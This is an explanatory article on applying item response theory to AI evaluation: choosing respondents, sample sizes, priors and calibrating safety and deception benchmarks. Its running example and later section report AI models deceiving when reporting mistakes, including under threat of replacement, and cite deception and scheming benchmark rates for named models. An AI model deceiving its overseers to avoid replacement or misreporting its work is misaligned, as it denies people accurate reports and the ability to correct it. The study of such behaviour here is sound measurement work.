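# What counts as a respondent when fitting item response models to AI systems

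## What respondents do in an item response model

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that use test answers to jointly estimate each test-taker's level on an unobserved trait and the properties of each question. Frederic Lord, Georg Rasch and Allan Birnbaum developed its main models for educational testing in the 1950s and 1960s, and many standardised tests now depend on it. Over the past decade, researchers have applied it to AI systems, mainly to shorten long benchmarks by keeping only the questions that distinguish between language models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to eight safety benchmarks, with 192 language models as the test-takers and safe responses as the correct answers.

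In a school exam each respondent is a student, but what counts as a respondent is an open question for language models. A developer can save the same model at many points in its training or fine-tune it into dozens of variants. A researcher can give it a character through a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) or ask it the same question a thousand times. Each saved version, variant, character or repetition could be a separate row in the data. How much the choice matters depends on how those rows affect the item response model's estimates.

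### The table and the curve

The data form a table with a row for each respondent, a column for each item and a 1 or a 0 in each cell. Suppose a researcher writes five scenarios in which an AI model has made a mistake at work and must report on it to the person in charge. The pressure to hide the mistake rises from scenario 1, where an honest report costs nothing, to scenario 5, where an honest report means that the company will replace the model. A deceptive report scores 1 and an honest one 0. Three invented rows might look like this:

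| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two-parameter logistic model gives the probability of a 1 in any cell:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the respondent's trait value, here the strength of its tendency to deceive. The item has a difficulty b, the trait value at which the probability of a 1 is one half, and a discrimination a, which sets how steeply that probability rises near b. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, called θ "ability" only for convenience and noted that the same models suit attitudes and other traits.

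Take scenario 3, with a = 1.5 and b = 1. For a model at θ = 0 the exponent is −1.5 × (0 − 1) = 1.5, and exp(1.5) is about 4.48, so P = 1/5.48, or 0.18. At θ = 1 the exponent is zero and P is exactly one half. At θ = 2 it is 0.82. With a discrimination of 0.5 the same three trait values would give 0.38, 0.50 and 0.62, and an answer would say much less about which model gave it. (Birnbaum also put a constant of about 1.7 in front of a, to bring the curve within 0.01 of the older normal one, and some authors still do. Published discriminations are comparable only after a check on this.)

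In a deception scenario, high pressure means low difficulty, because even a weak tendency to deceive is then enough to produce the behaviour. The calculations below assign the five scenarios difficulties of 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1, from mildest to harshest.

The one-parameter model, which Rasch developed, gives every item the same discrimination and lets only b vary. Birnbaum doubted that real tests were so uniform. In data from 3,805 examinees, he found that the correlation between item score and total test score ranged from about 0.31 to 0.67, even after he set aside the most extreme items. He used this correlation as an approximation to the item's correlation with the trait. Safety benchmarks look even less uniform. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted eight, found that discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each, and rejected the one-parameter model for all of them.

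### Calibration and scoring

Scoring, one of the two steps in fitting such a model, estimates a respondent's θ from its row of responses when the item parameters are already fixed. For example, Model B deceived only in scenarios 3, 4 and 5. With a = 1.5 for every scenario, the analyst multiplies five probabilities, using P where the model deceived and 1 − P where it stayed honest, to get the probability of this exact pattern. That probability is about 0.07 if θ is 0, 0.30 if θ is 1, 0.37 if θ is 1.5 and 0.31 if θ is 2. The estimate is the θ that makes the pattern most probable, which is just above 1.5.

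The five scenarios give only a rough estimate of θ. The information an item carries about θ is a²P(1 − P), which is largest when the respondent is equally likely to give either response. At θ = 1.5, the information from the five scenarios adds up to about 1.4, which gives a standard error of 0.84. Five more scenarios with the same spread of difficulties would reduce the standard error to 0.59. Adding more models to the table would hardly help. In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, added up to 1,000 new respondents to a fixed group of 100, and this had little effect on the precision of the original 100 trait estimates.

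A model's estimated θ can depend on which deceptions it commits as well as how many. Birnbaum showed that all the information the answers contain about θ is in a weighted count, where each 1 is weighted in proportion to its item's discrimination. Models B and C both deceived three times, so they get the same estimate if all the scenarios discriminate equally, but B gets a higher one if scenario 3 discriminates better than scenario 2. Jo and Wilson (2026) warn in *Position* that this weighting builds a definition of capability into the result, since two systems with the same raw accuracy can get different trait values.

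Calibration, the other task, estimates each item's parameters from its column of answers. If the trait values were known, the analyst could plot the answers to scenario 3 against them, fit an S-shaped curve, and read b from the point where the curve crosses one half and a from its slope. Because the trait values are unknown, the analyst has to estimate them and the item parameters from the same table. Takayama and Shimizu update the trait values with the item parameters held fixed, then update the item parameters with the trait values held fixed, and repeat until the estimates settle. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first estimate the item parameters by marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over an assumed distribution of trait values in the population. They then score each model with the item parameters fixed, assuming that trait values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance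 1.

That last assumption lowers Model B's estimate from about 1.5 to about 0.9. With only five answers, the score depends heavily on which population the analyst assumes Model B comes from.

Adding respondents reduces the error in the item parameters, much as adding items reduces the error in the trait values. Takayama and Shimizu simulated a 100-item test with between 25 and 1,000 respondents. From 100 respondents upward, the error in the item parameters was proportional to one over the square root of the number of respondents. When they kept 100 respondents and added items, the error in the trait values fell in the same way with the number of items. Halving the error in b therefore takes four times as many respondents, and halving the error in θ takes four times as many items.

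Very short columns can also make the fit fail. If every respondent deceives in scenario 5, no finite value of the difficulty b fits best, and its estimate goes towards minus infinity. If the respondents who deceive in scenario 3 all happen to have higher trait values than those who do not, the best curve is a vertical step, and the estimate of a grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues cite both cases as reasons they had to add prior distributions to stabilize the fit, even with 192 models.

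### The respondents set the scale

The formula contains θ and b only as the difference θ − b, multiplied by a. If an analyst subtracts any number m from all trait values and difficulties, divides the results by any positive number s, and multiplies every discrimination by s, the probabilities stay the same. Because the data don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, the analyst has to choose them, usually by setting the mean of the calibration respondents' trait values to 0 and the variance to 1.

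The item parameters therefore depend on the respondents. Scenario 3 has a difficulty of b = 1 and a discrimination of a = 1.5 on a scale defined by one group of models. Suppose a second group is more inclined to deceive and less varied, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the first group's scale. Calibrated on the second group alone, the same scenario has a difficulty of (1 − 1)/0.5 = 0 and a discrimination of 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The scenario's wording and the probability that any given model will deceive in it have not changed, but a reader who saw only the two sets of parameters might well conclude that the scenario had become easier and less informative.

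The trait scale is only partly arbitrary. Birnbaum pointed out that an analyst may define the scale by adopting any rising curve for a single item. Data can then confirm or refute a proposed curve for a second item. In the two-parameter model, changing the scale's origin and unit preserves the order of the difficulties and the ratios of the gaps between them. But a sentence like "this scenario has a difficulty of 2" is meaningful only if it specifies the group of respondents used to set the origin and unit.

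In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects, the median difficulty was 2.3 for high school mathematics and −0.9 for high school government and politics. Each subject has its own scale, which measures difficulty in standard deviations from the average ability of a particular set of entries on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. A different set of entries would give different figures.

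A lack of variety among respondents can distort difficulty estimates as well as change their scale. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) examines the use of language models in place of human examinees to calibrate tests. According to the paper, when the simulated examinees vary too little, difficulty estimates become unreliable, especially for easy items that nearly all of them get right, and cover a narrower range than estimates from humans. Rescaling alone would widen the range for such a group, so the narrowing must also reflect how the analysts fixed the scale's unit or how the simulated examinees answered.

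### Two assumptions about independence

The word "independence" covers two separate assumptions in this field, and a data set can satisfy one while it badly violates the other.

Local independence means that, given θ, one respondent's answers to different items are independent, which is what justified multiplying Model B's five probabilities together. The columns can still be correlated, since models that deceive in scenario 4 will also tend to deceive in scenario 5, but the trait value must account for all of that correlation. The assumption fails if, say, scenarios 4 and 5 share a cover story that some models recognise as a test. Those models will behave alike in both for a reason unrelated to θ, so the two scenarios will carry less information than two separate ones, and the standard error of the trait value will be too small. Jo and Wilson think that AI systems violate this kind of assumption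 systematically, because phrasing, sampling settings and the surrounding context shift their performance in structured ways rather than causing the random slips that test theory assumes.

The second assumption is that, given the trait values and item parameters, one model's answers carry no further information about another model's. If Models B and C are both fine-tuned from one base model and have inherited the same misreading of scenario 2, their answers to it are closer to one answer recorded twice than to two independent answers. In the extreme case, where every row of a table is duplicated, refitting leaves the estimates unchanged but shrinks the reported standard errors by a factor of 1.4, even though the copies add no information.

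Respondents can resemble one another in their trait values or in how their responses depart from the curve. Two models with similar trait values still give two separate pieces of evidence about the curve near those values, though they do affect the mean and variance that set the scale. Shared departures from the curve, as with the misreading above, are a more serious problem because the fitting procedure counts them as separate confirmations.

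Rasch, in *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, made both assumptions in a single sentence: "All answers, given the parameters, are stochastically independent." Takayama and Shimizu make them separately. To calculate the error in the item parameters, they treat each respondent's whole row of answers as one unit and assume that the rows are independent. To calculate the error in the trait values, they treat each item's column as one unit and assume that the columns are independent. They add that related language models can violate the first assumption and dependent benchmark items the second, and that grouping the answers in this way does not fix either problem.

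The choice of respondent mainly affects the assumption that rows are independent. Item writers have some control over how much the columns, which are items, depend on one another, but the analyst's choice of rows determines how much ancestry the respondents share before any data are collected.

### How many respondents human testing asks for

Researchers who work with human respondents have rules of thumb for how many respondents calibration needs, and these rules differ a good deal. The most demanding common one comes from COSMIN, a checklist that reviewers use to judge studies of health questionnaires. Its top rating requires at least 200 respondents for one-parameter models and 1,000 for two-parameter models. *COSMIN Risk of Bias checklist for systematic reviews of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* (Mokkink, de Vet and colleagues, 2017) describes the suggested sample sizes as basic rules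 and allows a smaller sample if a study explains why it is adequate.

Applied researchers often accept smaller samples. *Psychometric evaluation of the 28-item coping orientation to problems experienced inventory* fitted two-parameter models to the answers of 348 parents. It says there is no standard requirement for sample size and gives a suggested minimum of 250 to 500 respondents, with at least 10 per item.

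In *Sample Size and Item Calibration Stability*, Linacre (1994) works out how many respondents the one-parameter model needs for a given precision. With N respondents, the standard error of an item's difficulty is between 2/√N, when the items suit the group well, and 3/√N, when most of the group answers alike. These errors are in logits, the natural unit of the formula above when a = 1. About 30 people are enough to estimate a difficulty to within one logit with 95% confidence, and about 100 are enough to estimate it to within half a logit. Linacre recommends 250 for high-stakes use. He also says an item should have at least eight answers of each kind before its difficulty is trusted to within a logit.

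The gap between 30 and 1,000 comes partly from the extra parameter, since a slope is harder to estimate than a location, and partly from different standards for how accurate the estimates must be. *Sample-Size Planning in Item-Response Theory* (Schroeders and Gnambs, 2025) recommends choosing the sample size by simulation instead. The researcher repeatedly generates artificial data from the planned design, fits the model to each dataset, and checks how large the errors are at each sample size.

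All of these figures are for people, each of whom has one row in the data and most of whom are unrelated. Even the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected fall far short of the strictest figure, and an evaluation of a dozen frontier models does not meet the most lenient.

### What a probability of 0.3 means

A fitted item response model might give a probability of 0.3 that a respondent at some trait value will deceive in some scenario. *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models* (Holland, 1990) distinguishes two ways to read such a number. On the "stochastic subject" reading, the respondent itself behaves randomly, so an AI system put through the scenario many times would deceive in about 30% of the repetitions. On the random-sampling reading, the probability comes from drawing respondents at random, and 30% of all the AI systems with this trait value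 will deceive. On this second reading, each system may be perfectly consistent, with some deceiving every time and the others never.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, stress that one reading is a theory of individuals and the other is a theory of differences between individuals. Connecting them requires an additional assumption, local homogeneity, which holds that the curve has the same form within each respondent as it has across respondents. This assumption does not follow from the rest of the model, and the model's fit is no evidence for it. It also cannot be tested with people, because a person remembers the question. A proper test would need independent replications, with something like brainwashing between them to erase that memory.

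Ordinary data cannot distinguish the two readings of a 0.3 probability of deception. Suppose ten AI models have the same trait value and each is run once, where a run is a single sampled answer or episode. Both readings predict three deceptions. The predictions differ if each model is run 40 times. If every model has its own 0.3 chance of deceiving on each run, each should deceive about 12 times. If the models are consistent, three will deceive in all 40 runs and the other seven in none.

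Takayama and Shimizu observe that an evaluator can put the same question to an unchanged language model in separate sessions, which makes roughly independent repetitions much easier to arrange than with people, though not automatic. Few evaluators repeat questions this way when they calibrate items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one answer per model and item, at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness from a model's output. A probability of 0.3 in a table like theirs is most naturally read as a share of models.

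### Twelve rows, or 120, or 4,800

In a fuller version of the deception study, the researcher gives the five scenarios to 12 models. Each model plays 10 personas, which are characters or dispositions assigned by the system prompt, such as a cautious accountant or an ambitious salesman. The researcher runs every combination of model, persona and scenario 40 times. The resulting 24,000 scored reports can be arranged in the table in at least three ways. The last column applies Linacre's range as if each row supplied a single 0 or 1 per scenario and all rows were independent.

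| One row for each | Rows | What a cell contains | Standard error of a difficulty, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 12 | The share of 400 runs that were deceptive | 0.58 to 0.87 |
| Model and persona | 120 | The share of 40 runs that were deceptive | 0.18 to 0.27 |
| Run | 4,800 | A single 0 or 1 | 0.03 to 0.04 |

The apparent precision improves twentyfold from the top line to the bottom one, although the researcher has collected no more reports. With 12 rows, the scenarios cannot meet Linacre's requirement of eight answers of each kind, however the models answer. A study with 4,800 rows is larger than any of the guidelines for human respondents requires.

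The first two ranges are somewhat pessimistic, because a share of 40 or 400 runs varies less than a single answer. Takayama and Shimizu found in their simulations that respondents who give a graded value between 0 and 1 calibrate items more efficiently than respondents who give one binary answer. Four hundred runs can measure one model's response to scenario 3 very precisely, but the study still has only 12 cases for predicting how a thirteenth model would respond. In Takayama and Shimizu's terms, repeated queries to a fixed model may reduce the noise in its observations but do not create additional independent respondents. The effective number of respondents, meaning the number of independent ones that would give the same precision, may therefore be far below 4,800.

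To build the largest table, with 4,800 rows of five answers, the researcher has to decide which episodes to join into one respondent, a decision the other two tables don't require. Run 17 of scenario 1 and run 17 of scenario 2 are separate episodes that share only the model, the persona and a run number. Any other pairing of runs within the same model and persona would be just as good.

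## Treating each distinct model as a respondent

Most researchers who fit item response models to AI systems treat each distinct model as one respondent. For example, *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) treats language models as respondents, benchmark questions as items and correctness as the response. Researchers who give attitude questionnaires to language models mostly do the same. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) follows earlier work in treating each model as an individual, but notes that it is unclear whether a language model is an individual or a population.

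The main argument for the convention is that people make decisions about models rather than individual runs. A company trains a model, releases it under a name, and can delay or withdraw it. Customers and regulators compare it with its competitors. A leaderboard exists to show how models differ, and one trait value per model does that.

Models also differ consistently enough for an outsider to identify them by their answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues retested 16 models on a commercial service with 500 items each and tried to match the new answers to those they had collected earlier. They identified 13 of 14 distinct models, and their method did not separate two catalogue entries that appeared to be one model under two names. Separately trained models come closer than any other kind of row to the independence that calibration assumes, although a leaderboard full of related fine-tuned models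 loses much of this advantage.

A calibrated benchmark also lets an evaluator place the next model using only a few items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ranked models on three benchmarks of 296 to 1,318 items using about ten items per model, choosing each item based on the model's earlier answers. The rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, reached a correlation of 0.91 on a benchmark of 5,694 items using only six items.

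### What each row holds fixed

A row labeled with a model's name records how that model answered under one set of conditions. For Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, those conditions were a single answer at a temperature of zero, a limit of 1,024 tokens, and whatever version of the model the service was running that day. The version can affect the results considerably. When the researchers tested one model again two months later, its scores changed on 33.6% of the items in TruthfulQA, a truthfulness benchmark. Ordinary variation between repetitions would have changed about 2%.

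Other conditions can matter as much. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which tests seven models in software work, found similar overall deception rates for Chinese and English prompts, but some models behaved very differently in the two languages. When a model works as an agent, its results also depend on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and returns their results. The Stanford AIMS Lab considers the scaffold as important as the model on such tasks. A trait value from an agent benchmark therefore describes the model and scaffold together, even if the row is labeled with only the model's name.

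An evaluator can relax some of these conditions and still keep one row per model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, collected 25 responses per model to each of 35 workplace scenarios, at a temperature of 1. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gave every model each questionnaire item 30 times, then weighted the repetitions so that each model counted once, keeping the effective number of respondents at 25. Averaging over prompts or languages would work the same way.

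### The largest calibration on safety benchmarks

The 192 models in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues range from 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters and include both downloadable and proprietary ones. The eight benchmarks initially contained 5,255 items. Five test whether a model refuses harmful requests, one whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful, one how it handles potentially harmful health questions, and one whether it answers truthfully. The desired response on each item is scored 1, so a high trait value means safer behaviour, whereas in the deception scenarios it means less safe behaviour.

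The researchers removed items without valid scores and items on which every model scored the same, which left 5,067. They had little choice about the second group, since such items have no finite difficulty. But whether every model scores the same on an item depends on which models are included, so adding a more error-prone model could bring a discarded item back.

They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark and compared the resulting trait values. Three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variance between models. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 on the benchmark that rewards answering. A single safety score would therefore hide this trade-off. Treating each distinct model as a respondent suits this kind of analysis because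 it concerns how models differ from one another.

The cohort is a convenience sample of 192 models that one service offered. Five developers (Alibaba, Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Z.ai) made 100 of them, including 36 from Alibaba alone. OpenAI's GPT-5 generation appears only in its mini and nano sizes. Six models are from Anthropic, and three of those dropped out of the cross-benchmark comparisons because of missing responses. Of the 192 models, 169 had complete responses, and 134 of those had a valid score on every retained item.

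Other studies have a similar difficulty. Spagliardi and colleagues took most of their data from a public leaderboard, had between 29 and 82 models per benchmark, and warn that the item parameters are specific to those models. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) had 1,000 models but describe them as a leaderboard rather than a designed sample. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) selected 114 models so that no two had answers correlating at 0.8 or more. This removes near-duplicates but doesn't make the remaining models representative of any wider group. Whether a complete set of frontier models is a sample of anything is a separate question.

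Fonseca Rivera and colleagues accept that future models will need their own calibration. To test on held-out models, they split the cohort randomly, with 75% for calibration and 25% for testing, so older and newer models from the same developers could fall on both sides. Good results on such a split show that the items work for other models from the same mix. An evaluator who wants to score next year's models would learn more from a split by release date.

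### Why the best items look better than they are

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked how stable their item parameters were by randomly splitting the cohort in half and calibrating the items separately on each half. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half, compared their discrimination in the second, and repeated this for ten random splits. The items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests that a model should refuse. An item with a discrimination of 3 in the first half would typically fall to about 0.8 in the second on AdvBench, or 1.1 on HarmBench.

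The loss matters because information depends on the square of discrimination. If the estimate from the second half is more accurate, an item that keeps 28% of its discrimination has only 8% of the peak information estimated in the first calibration. The reported standard errors for a short test built from such items would be far too small.

Most of this shrinkage can occur without any change in how the models behave. An estimated discrimination is a true value plus an error, so a researcher who picks the items with the highest estimates also favours items with large positive errors. Suppose 520 items, the number in AdvBench, all have a true discrimination of 1.5, and the estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.5. The top 25 estimates will average about 2.5. In a second sample the errors are new, so the same items will average about 1.5, or 59% of their first average.

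Difficulty is much easier to estimate. Paquin and Jain calibrated 14,042 questions from the MMLU benchmark on two random groups of 500 leaderboard models, and the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992. The comparison favors difficulty, since each group had about five times as many models as the halves above and the correlation covers all items rather than a selected few. The correlation also measures stability only within that leaderboard. The 1,000 models reduce to 50 combinations of model family and size, so many models in each group were related to models in the other.

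The model comparison by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also suggests that 192 models are too few to measure each item's discrimination well. They rejected the one-parameter model using a likelihood-ratio test, but that model has the better Bayesian information criterion on seven of the eight benchmarks. They attribute this to the size of the criterion's penalty, which for each added parameter is the logarithm of the number of respondents. Both results could well be right. The items would then differ in discrimination, but some 170 complete rows would be too few to estimate by how much for hundreds of items at once.

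### Perfect splits and what a prior adds

The least stable estimates come from items that split the cohort perfectly, for which the estimated discrimination grows without limit. For example, suppose four models have known trait values of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and only the upper two deceive in a scenario with a difficulty of 0. The probability of exactly these answers is 0.26 if the discrimination is 1, 0.65 if it is 3 and 0.99 if it is 10, and it keeps rising towards 1 as the discrimination increases.

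Small cohorts can produce such splits by chance. For an item with a true discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0, and models spread evenly through a normal distribution, the answers split perfectly about 9% of the time with 12 models and about 0.25% of the time with 24. In larger cohorts, the risk comes from lopsided items. If only one of 96 models fails an item, and that model has the lowest trait value, the split is again perfect. Safety benchmarks have many lopsided items because most models do well on them.

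A prior distribution prevents runaway estimates by favoring values judged plausible in advance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on the item's intercept, which combines difficulty with discrimination. With these priors, the top 25 items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench, and most estimates hardly changed.

The resulting finite estimates depend partly on the prior. Under a log-normal prior with a median of 1, the default in the software that Spagliardi and colleagues used, the most probable discrimination for the four answers above is about 0.9. If four more models repeat the pattern, it rises to about 1.9. In both cases the answers alone would give an infinite estimate, so the finite value mainly reflects how much data was combined with the prior.

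Part of the improvement from 28% to 68% must also come from the prior, because both halves are calibrated with the same one, which makes them agree more whether or not they are closer to the truth. A prior strong enough to fix every discrimination at 1 would give 100% retention but provide no information about how the items differ. The held-out models provide better evidence that the discriminations carry real information. On three benchmarks, ten adaptively chosen items estimated these models' full scores with 18 to 34% less error than ten random items. By 50 items, that advantage had disappeared on five of the eight benchmarks, so the discriminations are most useful when the test is very short.

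Land and Bikel used hard limits instead, keeping discriminations between 1/15 and 15 and difficulties between −2 and 2, and reported that their results were not sensitive to the exact limits. They wanted to find wrongly labelled benchmark questions, which is less demanding than measuring how informative each question is.

### Small, skewed and clustered cohorts

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well standard estimation methods work on data like those from AI benchmarks. They took item parameters and capability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated artificial data under three item response models, and tried to recover the known values. They compared four methods over 18,000 simulated conditions: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo (which draws many plausible parameter sets at random),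 variational inference (a faster approximation) and a neural network. Classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable item parameters and model rankings when there were few AI models or when the models' trait values were far from normally distributed.

The shape of the distribution matters partly because researchers usually assume it. Spagliardi and colleagues assumed that trait values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when estimating them. On one benchmark of 1,000 hostile dialogues, 67 of their 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, and the trait values of those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Under the assumed distribution, only about 12% of models should lie above 1.19. Spagliardi and colleagues consider the wide range a strength because it separates models whose raw scores are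 close together. But raw scores of 0.957 and 0.999 differ by 42 dialogues, and the size of the corresponding difference in trait value depends heavily on the prior and the estimated discriminations.

Models that cluster on the scale cause a different problem. If half sit near −1 and half near 1, the data give the rate at which an item produces a response of 1 only near those two positions. A two-parameter curve can pass through any two such points that rise from left to right, so the data provide no test of the curve's shape between them.

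The fit can fail when there are very few models. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes an attempt to fit the two-parameter model to 15 language models, with a penalty to keep the discriminations moderate. No discrimination exceeded 1.70, but the other estimates spread out to compensate, with trait values from −15.9 to 11.1 and difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2, and the procedure never converged. The one-parameter model did converge on the same data and preserved the ranking of the language models.

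The choice of software adds to the error. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) reports simulations in which py-irt, a variational package, recovered discriminations and difficulties much less accurately than the other methods. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted their safety benchmarks with py-irt at close to its default settings.

### Deception scenarios when most models are honest

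No one appears to have published a calibration of graded deception scenarios on a set of distinct models. The nearest work is a group of 2026 benchmarks that vary the conditions of a scenario and report how often each model misbehaves. SWE-DeceptionBench tested seven models, AM-Bench ten, and *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) nine. *SchemeArena* (2026), which changes scheming scenarios one factor at a time, tested five. Linacre's rule of eight answers of each kind requires at least 16 respondents, so none of these studies could calibrate even one item to that standard with one answer per model.

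Xu and colleagues wrote 1,532 tasks in pairs. The neutral version contains only routine requirements, and the induced version adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict of goals. In one family of tasks, an agent uses tools and must report what happened. Six of the nine models deceived in fewer than 10% of the neutral versions, and the highest rate was 24%. If those rates applied equally to every task, all nine models would be honest on 39% of the tasks, and a researcher would have to discard those items. The real share is probably higher because deception tends to concentrate in certain tasks. In the induced versions, the rates ranged from 27% to 81%, and by the same calculation only about 0.2% of the items would have nine identical answers.

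A model that scores zero on every item is as hard to handle as an item with all zeros. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had misbehavior rates close to zero in every threat category of AM-Bench. If a model never deceives, the data show only that its trait value is below the range the scenarios can measure, and any specific estimate comes from the prior.

Adding weaker or less carefully trained models would restore the variation, but the estimates for the rarely triggered scenarios would then depend mostly on those models. In the earlier example, the five scenarios have difficulties from 3 down to −1 and a discrimination of 1.5. If ten frontier models all have a trait value of −2 and are run once each, there is an 87% chance that none of them deceives in scenarios 1 to 3. If the researcher adds 40 older models with trait values around 0.5, each has about a one-in-three chance of deceiving in scenario 3, which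 gives enough variation to estimate that scenario's difficulty and discrimination.

Those parameters describe the older models, however. To apply them to the frontier models, the researcher has to extend the curve from 0.5 down to −2, where it predicts deception in 1.1% of cases. If the discrimination were 1 instead of 1.5, the prediction would be 4.7%, about four times as high. Judging by the split-half results, errors of that size in the discrimination are common, even after priors have stabilized the fit.

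Weaker models' answers may also partly reflect competence rather than honesty. A weak model may misreport its work because it lost track of what happened, which is why SWE-DeceptionBench scores hallucinations and capability failures separately from deception. It may also answer honestly only because it missed the reason to deceive. Zhang and colleagues reveal threats and opportunities only indirectly, through emails and other material, and observe that a model can miss them entirely. If many of the 1s come from weak models' confusion and many of the 0s from their inattention, a scale calibrated on those answers partly measures competence.

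Harsher scenarios are a better remedy because they create variation among the models that the evaluator cares about. But they can be too harsh. In the induced versions of Xu and colleagues' long-running tasks, three of the nine models deceived more than 98% of the time. Harsher scenarios also leave the mild end of the scale uncalibrated, because they provide little information about how strong a tendency must be before a model deceives under no pressure.

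In the same long-running tasks, the order of two models reversed between the neutral and induced versions, a problem that choosing different scenarios would not fix. Grok 4.5 deceived 3% of the time in the neutral versions and Claude Opus 5 58%, but in the induced versions the rates were nearly 100% for Grok 4.5 and 83% for Claude Opus 5. No pair of trait values can reproduce these rates in a two-parameter model with positive discriminations, because every curve rises with the trait value, so the AI model with the higher value must be more likely to deceive in every scenario. A scale for such models would need at least two traits, perhaps one for how readily a model deceives unprompted and another for how strongly it responds to inducement. Nine rows are too few to estimate even one trait well.

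## Treating checkpoints and fine-tuned versions as respondents

A researcher with only a dozen frontier models can add respondents by including checkpoints and fine-tuned versions of those models. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training, and a fine-tuned version is a copy trained further on new data. These versions have different weights, so they are different systems, unlike personas or repeated runs of a single model.

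Checkpoints and fine-tuned versions are also plentiful. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, applied item response models to 6,612 checkpoints, more than 30 times the number of models in the largest safety calibration. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, note that a large company may run hundreds or thousands of training experiments a day and throw away most of the outputs, which could instead serve as rows in the response matrix.

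Checkpoints also cover the scale better than released models, most of which bunch at the safe or capable end. A training run starts with a network that can do almost nothing and passes through every level up to that of the finished model. Truong and colleagues found that the trait value rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so checkpoints saved at each doubling of compute should be about evenly spaced along the trait. Checkpoints saved at equal intervals of training time would be spaced less evenly. There are 6.6 doublings between the 1% mark and the end of a run, and half of these checkpoints would fall in the last doubling, which covers only 15% of the range.

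### Artificial crowds

The idea began as a way to replace human test-takers. Lalor and colleagues wanted item difficulties for datasets far too large for people to answer, so they built an "artificial crowd" of neural networks. They used two tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and deciding whether a phrase from a film review is positive or negative. They already had answers from 1,000 online workers for a sample of items from each task.

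The researchers trained 1,000 networks per task, all of them LSTMs, a type of network common before transformers. They gave each network a random subset of the training data and replaced some of the correct labels with wrong ones. Networks with plenty of clean data did well, while those with little data or many wrong labels did poorly, so the networks covered a wide range of ability.

The researchers then fitted the one-parameter model separately to the workers and to the networks and compared how the two fits ranked the items by difficulty. The rank correlation was 0.41 for the sentence pairs and 0.33 for the film reviews. With a crowd of more complex networks, the correlations rose to 0.50 and 0.39. Two halves of the human data correlated at about 0.99.

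More networks would not have closed the gap, because by Linacre's rule 1,000 independent rows already put the standard error of a difficulty below 0.1 logits. Different items were hard for the networks and for people. One item paired a sentence about two dogs playing in snow with one about a cat asleep on a floor. This contradiction was the easiest item for the LSTMs but ranked 168th for the workers, many of whom had called it neutral. A phrase that praised a film just by naming Anthony Hopkins was ninth easiest for people and 103rd for the LSTMs, since the words alone gave little evidence of praise.

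Someone testing AI systems may not care whether people agree about the difficulties, and Lalor and colleagues doubt that any gold standard for difficulty exists. But difficulties estimated from small or half-trained networks may also not hold for a frontier model. Adding more of these networks makes the estimates more precise only for similar systems.

*Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?* (2021) extended the comparison to transformers. In *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021) worried that strong models alone would give a poor fit, so they included weaker models and took each of 18 transformers at five stages of training, which made 90 rows. Training a frontier model a thousand times is not feasible, so checkpoints are an affordable way to get many respondents. However, the rows then no longer come from separate training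 runs.

### Calibrating on some models and scoring others

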